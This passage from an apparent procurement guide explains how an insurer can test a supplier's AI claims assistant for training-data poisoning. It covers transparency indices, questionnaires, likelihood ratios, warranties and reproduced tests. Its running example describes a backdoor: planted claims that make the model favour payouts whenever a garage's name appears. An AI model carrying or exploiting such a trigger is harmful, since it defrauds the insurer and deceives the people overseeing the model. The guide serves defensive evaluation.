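| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | Yes | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon, Nova Premier | No | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI, o3 | No | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Midjourney V7 | No | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | 0% | 0% |
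| xAI, Grok 3 | No | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 31% | 15% |

IBM was the only company to disclose where its licensed data came from, so the insurer's supplier can't be expected to know this about another developer's model. A supplier would still be wrong to say that no developer would disclose this, although IBM may not offer the model the supplier needs. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from discussing their data, but they also think the wide range of scores shows that disclosure is largely a company's own choice.

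A high score doesn't mean the data was clean. Poisoning doesn't appear in the definition of any of the 20 indicators on data. Three of them cover how and why a company processed its data, and a company could satisfy those by describing its quality filters. For some indicators, a company can earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. IBM's full marks for data properties are more useful, because they mean a third party had direct access to the training data and could have searched it.

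The average fell from 58 in 2024, but much of that may be due to a harder test. More than half of the indicators were new, and the researchers tightened others. Only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14 the year before. The scores also describe models from the first half of 2025, and most of these developers have since released newer ones. The insurer should use the table to decide how hard to press its supplier, not to choose a model.

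### Open weights and interface-only models

The supplier of the claims assistant may have downloaded the upstream model, or it may send each claim to the upstream developer's servers for processing. The insurer should find out early which it does, because this determines what anyone outside the upstream developer can check.

A supplier that downloads the model's weights can compare their hash with the developer's, run a backdoor scanner and keep a copy for as long as it likes. If researchers later publish a better scanner, the supplier can run it on the same model. Nobody else can change the assistant without access to the supplier's computers.

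Public weights don't come with public training data, however. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the established definition of open-source AI requires. Such disclosure is possible, since a public consortium in Switzerland released a national model together with its data and training code. In the transparency index, the five developers with public weights averaged 52% on data acquisition, compared with 18% for the others. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for most of that difference. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged 22%, and a supplier is at least as likely to use their models.

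A supplier that can reach a model only through an interface has just the model's name and access credentials. It can't compute a hash of the weights, and it can run only the tests that any other user could run. It may not even know when the model changes. If the supplier's software requests "the latest version" and the upstream developer replaces the model behind that label, the assistant will run on weights that the supplier never tested. The supplier will have done nothing wrong, but its test report and audit will still describe the old model.

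Developers differ in how well they help customers avoid this. All 13 companies in the index publish a log of changes. But Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions, and Wan and colleagues warn that this can make it hard for companies building on a model to be sure they are using the right one. If the developer offers a fixed version, the supplier should use it and ask when it will be withdrawn. The supplier will then have to fine-tune a newer model on its claims and retest it.

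The supplier can also watch for changes itself, for example by running the same 200 old claims through the assistant every Monday. Even an unchanged model may give slightly different answers, so the supplier first needs to know how much they normally vary. If two or three recommendations usually change from week to week but 24 change one Monday, the model, its settings or the instructions around it have probably changed. The supplier can then ask the developer what happened and repeat its other tests. Like any replay of old claims, though, this test would probably miss a backdoor.

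Open weights have drawbacks that the insurer should weigh before insisting on them. The best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones, according to estimates in Mozilla's report, though sorting claims may not require the best model. A small supplier may also protect the model files less well than a large developer protects its servers.

Closed models have an advantage when a flaw is found after release. Suppose an upstream developer discovers that somebody planted documents in its pre-training text. If customers use the model through the developer's servers, the developer can write to all of them and replace the model for everyone at once. If it published the weights, it may not know who downloaded them. The supplier would then have to read the announcement itself and realise that its assistant, perhaps after two rounds of fine-tuning, is built on the affected version.

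The EU summary and California's AB 2013 page are too slow for this, and neither is an incident notice. If a developer updates its EU summary every six months, the update could appear long after the insurer has paid a few hundred fraudulent claims. The insurer can put a deadline for warnings in its contract, but the deadline should run from when the supplier ought to have known about the problem. If it ran from when the supplier actually knew, it would never start for a supplier that didn't read the developer's announcements.

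### Questions to send

All of these are for the supplier, which should be able to answer them even if the upstream developer never replies.

| Question | Weak answer | Supporting record | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which upstream model and exact version does the assistant use, do you have the weights, and did its developer build it on an earlier model?" | "We use a leading language model." | The hash of the downloaded weights, or the fixed version name in the software's settings | What data trained that version |
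| "What did the upstream developer give you about its training data, on what date, and does any of it concern deliberate poisoning?" | "The developer complies with the EU AI Act." | The documentation itself, or a dated list of its contents if it is confidential | Whether the developer's account is accurate and complete |
| "Which of our questions did you forward to the developer, and what did it reply, in its own words?" | "They take security very seriously." | The correspondence, including any refusal | Anything the developer declined to answer |
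| "What did you test on the upstream model before you built on it, and can you still run that version?" | "We rely on the developer's own testing." | A dated test report for the original model, separate from the one for the assistant | Whether the original model has a backdoor that your tests missed |
| "Can the developer change the model without your agreement, and how would you notice?" | "The developer notifies us of major updates." | The contract terms on versions, and the results of a regular test on fixed claims | Whether a change too small to show up in the test matters |
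| "If the developer found poisoned data tomorrow, who at your company would hear of it, and how soon would you tell us?" | "We monitor the news." | A named contact, a subscription to the developer's security notices and the record of the last warning you handled | Whether the developer would find the poison or announce it |

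## How much a completed questionnaire proves

The supplier has returned the insurer's questionnaire. It answered every question about its own data, attached a few documents and wrote "yes" when asked whether it screens for poisoned examples. The insurer has to decide how much more confident this should make it that the screening would catch something like the garage backdoor. That depends on how easily a supplier without a working defence could have given the same answer.

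### How far an answer should change the buyer's mind

Statisticians measure the strength of a piece of evidence with the likelihood ratio. For a questionnaire, this is the probability of an answer if the defence works, divided by its probability if the defence does not work:

LR = P(answer | defence works) / P(answer | defence does not work)

A ratio of 1 means suppliers with and without a working defence would give the answer equally often, so the insurer learns nothing from it. A ratio above 1 counts in the supplier's favour, and one below 1 counts against the supplier.

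Suppose the insurer initially believes that half of all suppliers have working screening. In this invented example, 98% of suppliers with working screening answer "yes", but so do 80% of those without it, because they run some kind of check and read the question generously. Out of 100 suppliers, 49 with working screening and 40 without it say yes. The chance that a supplier who says yes has working screening is therefore 49 in 89, or 55%, up from 50% before it answered.

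The insurer then asks for the dated screening log. Of the suppliers with working screening, 80% can produce one, and the rest kept poor records. Only 10% of the other suppliers can produce one. Suppliers with working screening therefore account for 40 of the 45 logs, so a log raises the insurer's estimate that a supplier's screening works from 50% to 89%.

| Reply | Suppliers with working screening | Suppliers without it | Likelihood ratio | Insurer's estimate, starting from 50% |
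|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 55% |
| "No" | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 9% |
| A dated log | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| No log | 20% | 90% | 0.2 | 18% |

An insurer that starts from a different probability can convert it to odds and multiply by the ratio. If it thinks only one supplier in five has working screening, its odds are 1 to 4. A "yes" then raises the probability from 20% to 23%, and a log raises it from 20% to 67%.

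The 10% in the table is probably too low, because a supplier can keep a perfect log of a check that never finds anything, and several of the screening methods that researchers have tested found almost none of the poison. If 40% of the suppliers without working screening could still produce a log, the ratio would fall to 2 and the log would raise the estimate only to 67%. The insurer can partly correct for this by checking whether the log lists the attacks the supplier tried its detector on and the share it caught, since such a log is much harder to produce without a working detector.

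Adding yes/no questions helps less than it seems to. If ten "yes" answers were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.225, together they would multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the insurer's estimate from 50% to 88%. But the same employee usually fills in the whole form, and someone who reads one question generously will read the other nine that way too. In the extreme case, the nine extra answers add nothing, and the estimate stays at the 55% it reached after the first.

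### What suppliers wrote on 39 FactSheets

The best evidence of what suppliers write in practice comes from a study of the GovAI Coalition's FactSheet, the form with open questions for companies that sell AI to public agencies. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 FactSheets completed by October 2025. They also spent about 20 hours interviewing 19 people who write or read these forms, nine from suppliers and ten from public bodies.

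Two researchers separately scored each answer on a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit. An answer scored 1 if it contained little or no relevant information, 2 if it was partial and 3 if it was substantive. The researchers settled their differences by discussion.

Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score, ten got the middle one, and seven gave a substantive answer. One supplier in the lowest group wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images", and another that its data was "collected with proprietary methods". Even suppliers in the middle group rarely said how they got their data or whom it described. For example, a company that sells a tool for reviewing building permits said its data came from old municipal project files,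 but didn't say which municipalities.

Answers about performance were no better. Of the 39 suppliers, 21 reported no results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned a metric without giving a number. Others gave a figure, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", but didn't describe the test. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so a buyer could not have repeated any of them.

Kuehnert and colleagues scored how much information the answers contained, not whether it was true. Still, their examples show why so many answers have a likelihood ratio close to 1. One supplier described its training data as "diverse, open-source datasets curated from the Internet". That phrase would fit nearly any language model, and a supplier could have written it with excellent data controls or with none.

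The suppliers said they wrote so little because they believed that anything they sent to a government agency could become public under freedom-of-information law and end up with a competitor. They regarded their methods, such as how they fine-tune a model, as their main advantage over other companies. Many had also built on another company's model and could not see its training data, so they had nothing to disclose about it. Some suggested that the form should let them tick the name of a common upstream model instead.

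Suppliers and agencies also wanted different things from the form. Because the coalition publishes completed FactSheets in a searchable registry, suppliers treated them partly as advertising, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. Some agencies used the form to judge whether a system was good enough to buy. The coalition's review mostly checked whether a supplier had filled in every field, not whether the answers were accurate.

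Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet is useful for starting a conversation with a supplier but does not work as a stand-alone assessment. They advise the coalition not to certify products on the basis of FactSheets alone, and suggest that agencies follow up with independent audits, pilot projects or tests of the system, and share their experiences as customers with one another.

The insurer's supplier may well answer more fully. The FactSheets were voluntary and often public, and even those with restricted access went to government agencies. An insurer is a private company and can sign a confidentiality agreement, which removes the worry about public records, but the supplier would still lack information about upstream data. On the other hand, the suppliers in the study had chosen to join a coalition that promotes disclosure, so they were probably more willing than most. Kuehnert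 and colleagues also acknowledge that their scoring involved judgement, including about which answers to score under which heading. The FactSheet does not ask about poisoning, so the study can't show how the 39 suppliers would have answered a direct question about it.

The suppliers' reasons also affect how the insurer should read a vague answer. On a public form, a company with good data controls has almost as much reason to be vague as a company with none, so a vague answer does little to distinguish them. Once both sides have signed a confidentiality agreement, the supplier has much less reason to be vague. If it still writes only a sentence about its own 100,000 claims, the insurer can reasonably lower its estimate of the supplier's data controls.

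### How answers compare with later findings

The insurer would most like to know how often a supplier's "yes" is false. Finding out would require inspecting many suppliers and comparing the results with their answers, and nobody seems to have done this for AI training data. Existing surveys of buyers only measure whether buyers believe the answers.

RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Management 2020* surveyed 154 people who manage supplier risk, about two-thirds of them in financial services. Only 34% said they believed suppliers' answers to security questionnaires, and 14% were highly confident that suppliers met the requirements. Their skepticism did not vary with the length of the questionnaire. The Cyentia Institute's *2024 State of Third-Party Risk Management* surveyed 112 security professionals and found that 4% were highly confident that questionnaire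 answers matched reality. The two questions differed slightly, so the fall from 14% to 4% may not mean much.

RiskRecon, which sponsored both surveys, sells security ratings that companies buy to supplement or replace questionnaires. Many of the people in the 2020 survey had attended its workshops. Whistic, which sells software for exchanging questionnaires, reports from its research with RiskRecon that more than half of respondents trust the information suppliers give them. "Trust" is weaker than "highly confident", so the results may not conflict, but each favors the product sold by the company that published it.

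Passing a questionnaire that nearly every supplier passes can't be strong evidence of working controls, however honest the answers are. In RiskRecon's 2020 survey, 81% of buyers' programmes reported that at least three-quarters of their suppliers passed without exception. Suppose 75% of suppliers pass, but only half have working controls. Even if every supplier with working controls passes, half of the others must also pass to make up the 75%. Suppliers with working controls are then at most twice as likely to pass as those without, and this likelihood ratio falls further as more suppliers pass.

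Individual cases allow a closer comparison between an answer and the truth. MORSECORP, an American defence contractor, had to implement a list of NIST security controls and report its own score, on a scale from −203 to 110, to the Department of Defense. In January 2021 it reported 104. In July 2022 an outside consultant told it that the real score was −142. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the company had implemented only 22% of the controls. It did not update its score in the government's system until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena.

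The company admitted these facts and paid $4.6 million to settle the case, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls it the first settlement over a contractor's failure to update its self-assessed score after an outside assessment produced a lower one. The company also admitted using an outside email host for more than four years without making sure the host met the required security standards. The insurer's supplier could make the same mistake with its data broker.

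This single case, which began with a whistleblower's lawsuit, doesn't show how common such gaps are, but it does show how large a gap can be on a form with precise questions and legal consequences for false answers. The whistleblower received $851,000 of the settlement. The insurer can't count on there being a whistleblower at its supplier.

In another case, Workado sold a program that was supposed to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. It claimed to have developed the program on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against misleading advertising, alleged that the model behind the program had been trained to work well only on academic writing. Workado also advertised 98% accuracy, but the National Law Review reports that independent testing found 53% on general text, hardly better than tossing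 a coin.

The FTC approved its final order in August 2025. Workado may no longer make claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. It must also report to the FTC on its compliance for several years. CyberScoop notes that Workado did not formally admit wrongdoing, so the claims in the complaint remain allegations.

In January 2025 the FTC finalised a similar order against IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software. The FTC alleged that the company falsely claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, and that it lacked evidence for its claims about accuracy and bias.

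Neither case involved poisoning, and the problem in the Workado case was easier to detect than a backdoor. A program trained only on academic writing does badly on blog posts, so testing it on ordinary blog posts can reveal the problem. The claims assistant would do well on ordinary claims even if it had the garage backdoor, so a similar test would not reveal it.

Some researchers have tried to avoid relying on suppliers' answers. Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest (2019) argue in *Risky Business* that audits and questionnaires lack objectivity and are hard to quantify. They studied how 3.2 billion outside measurements of nearly 37,000 organisations related to botnet infections, in which attackers take control of a company's computers. The data came from BitSight, a ratings company that employed one of the authors. Such ratings may help the insurer judge whether the supplier looks after its network,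 but nothing visible from the internet would reveal that a broker's employee added 250 false claims to a file.

### Why the insurer should still send one

A weak answer can still show the insurer where to look next. *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study based on interviews in Denmark, found that large customers send suppliers from 75 to 300 security questions. Interviewees said that a questionnaire can stand in for an audit report when a company has none, and that suppliers can use it to find their own weak areas. A small supplier may never have considered who can edit the broker's claims until a customer asked. It may then restrict access to the file before replying, in which case the insurer has improved the product without inspecting anything.

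Questionnaires also expose missing processes. If the insurer asks who reviews flagged claims and the supplier can't name anyone, the insurer has found a fault just by asking. The Ponemon-Sullivan Report's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments* found that 43% of suppliers' responses on average need follow-up or remediation. ProcessUnity's *The State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026) appears to draw on the same survey, and ProcessUnity sells software for managing these assessments, so it has an interest in showing that they find issues to follow up. The figure also includes any incomplete answers that needed a second email, so it doesn't mean that 43% of suppliers had a security problem.

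The answers also create a record. In the MORSECORP case, the government could compare −142 with 104 only because the company had put the 104 in writing. A salesperson's assurance by phone would have been much harder to use against the company. The insurer should therefore keep each answer with its date, the product version and the name of the person who gave it.

Finally, a completed form helps the insurer decide what to investigate further. Suppose the supplier answers fully about provenance and testing but writes only "automated review" about what happens to flagged claims. If the insurer can afford a specialist for only one day, it now knows to have her examine how flagged claims are handled. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using vague answers this way. One supplier in their study wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, and they suggest that an agency could ask what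 those reviews involve.

How the insurer asks may also affect how honestly suppliers answer. A public employee told Kuehnert and colleagues about a supplier that gave an honest but imperfect answer because it knew that nobody was trying to catch it out. An insurer that rejects every supplier with a weakness will teach suppliers to hide theirs. The insurer can instead say in advance which weaknesses would end the sale and which would only lead to more questions.

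### Contract terms that strengthen an answer

A supplier risks little by exaggerating on a form that has no legal force. Many contracts also have a clause that excludes earlier statements from the agreement, so the completed questionnaire may lose any weight it had once the insurer signs. The insurer can prevent this by attaching the answers to the contract and having the supplier warrant that they are accurate.

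A warranty changes the likelihood ratio. In the invented example, 80% of suppliers without working screening answered "yes". Suppose half of them would withdraw that answer if they had to pay for a false one, and some honest suppliers would also become more cautious. If 95% of suppliers with working screening and 40% of the others then answer "yes", the ratio rises from 1.2 to 2.4, and a "yes" raises the insurer's estimate that a supplier has working screening from 50% to 70%. The insurer learns most during the negotiation, when the supplier's lawyer first reads the answers and asks to change some of them.

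The warranty has to cover facts the supplier can know, such as that it screened the broker's delivery on 9 March, that the check removed 1,100 claims and that the log it sent is complete. No company can honestly promise that 100,000 claims contain no poison. The insurer should watch for the words "to the best of our knowledge", which protect a supplier that never looked. A warranty is worth only as much as the supplier can pay, and it doesn't help if the supplier is honestly mistaken.

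MORSECORP knew its real score for almost a year before it corrected the public one, so the contract should also require the supplier to correct any answer that turns out to be wrong within a fixed number of days. The insurer should add that this requirement covers errors the supplier learns about from its own consultants.

A right to see records lets the insurer check the warranty. The contract should list the records by name, such as the intake log, the screening log and the test reports, because a supplier can meet a request for "relevant documentation" with marketing material alone. It should also set how long the supplier must keep the records and how soon it must produce them.

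The contract should also require notice when the model changes and when the supplier learns of poisoned data. National Law Review's *Pre-Contract Due Diligence and Operational Safeguards for AI Vendor Engagements* (2026) advises customers to ask whether they will get advance notice of model updates, whether they can test a new version before it is deployed and what will happen to the old one. For the claims assistant, a change would include a new upstream model, another round of fine-tuning and a new delivery from the broker. The insurer should name data poisoning in the incident clause. Otherwise, the supplier could argue that the clause covers only break-ins and so excludes what the broker's employee did.

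Retesting keeps the answers current. The contract could require the supplier to repeat the planted-claims test for each new version, using a pattern the insurer chooses, and to keep the old version running until the new one passes. Both sides need to agree beforehand on who pays and what counts as a failure. Without a threshold, they will argue about whether 12 wrongful payments in 200 claims are due to a fault or to chance.

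The *National Law Review* article also recommends making the supplier responsible for what its subcontractors do or fail to do. This matters because the insurer has no contract with the broker. Under this term, a supplier that knows nothing about the broker's staff takes a financial risk, so it has a reason to find out.

The insurer can borrow some wording from the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) proposes a clause on language models that process government data. It was published in June 2026 and was open for comment until 3 August. According to the law firm Venable (2026), the proposed terms include a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a 30-day notice of material changes and a duty to supply compliance documents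 on request. The insurer should check whether there is a final version before copying from the draft.

Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft also defines four roles in the supply chain: the company that develops the model, the one that hosts it, the one that adapts it to a particular use and the one that delivers the finished product. Each role has its own duties, which the main contractor has to write into its contracts with those companies. The insurer's supplier would fill at least the last two roles. But none of the four definitions fits a company that only sells training data, so an insurer that copied the clause would have to add one for the broker.

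PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, called the duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A supplier that downloaded a free model may have only a standard licence from the developer, with no way to add the new terms. PilieroMazza, another law firm, says a contractor could also meet its duty to check other companies by obtaining attestations from them. An attestation names someone who vouches for the statement, but it may contain no more evidence than a "yes" on a form.

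The draft's main purpose is to protect the government's own data, for example by forbidding suppliers to train models on it. It also lets contractors withhold source code, model weights and trade secrets, and a supplier could claim that a screening log is a trade secret. The insurer should therefore take the deadlines from the draft but write its own clause on training records.

The insurer will have the most influence before it signs. In the Cyentia Institute's 2024 survey, 49% of programmes could block a new supplier over security concerns, but only 28% could end an existing contract for that reason. A buyer that plans to negotiate access to the logs after the first year may find that its own company won't let it end the contract if the supplier refuses.

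### From a bare assertion to a reproduced result

The insurer can place each answer on a rough scale according to how a supplier without a working defence might still have produced it.

| Level | Example for the garage backdoor | How a supplier without a working defence could still supply it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare assertion | "Yes, we screen for poisoning." | By reading the question generously |
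| 2. Specific explanation | An account of each step at which staff might notice 250 false claims | By describing steps that staff skip |
| 3. Warranted statement | The same account, attached to the contract, with a duty to correct it | By being honestly mistaken, or by betting that nobody will check |
| 4. Dated record | The screening log, with hashes that match the provenance record | By logging a check that finds nothing |
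| 5. Record that an outsider has checked | An auditor's report that the log is complete and matches the data | By running the same useless check for the auditor |
| 6. Measured result | A report that the screening removed 180 of 250 planted claims | By planting claims it was sure to find |
| 7. Result the buyer reproduced | The same test with a garage and planted claims that the insurer chose, and outputs that it measured itself | By having a defence that works only against this kind of attack |

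The order is not strict. An engineer's explanation that admits two weaknesses can be worth more than a tidy log. A measured result with no description of the test belongs near the top of the table, next to "yes". A certificate usually counts as level 5 for the processes in its scope and as level 1 for everything else.

Few answers will reach level 7, and most don't need to. The insurer can accept a bare assertion about the supplier's office hours. For the pre-training text, it will probably have to settle for level 2, or for level 4 if the upstream developer publishes unusually good records. For the screening of the broker's claims, a higher level is both possible and worth paying for.

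Reproducing a result can take fairly little work once the supplier has done the hard part. In the planted-claims test, the supplier's retrained copy of the assistant recommended quick payment for 61 of 100 claims when they included the garage's name and nine when they didn't. The insurer can ask for access to that copy, write 100 new claims and run each one with and without the name. If it gets 58 and 11, chance could easily explain the difference from the supplier's figures. If it gets 85 and 11, the supplier's test claims were probably unusual, and the insurer should ask who chose them before it relies on any other number in the report.
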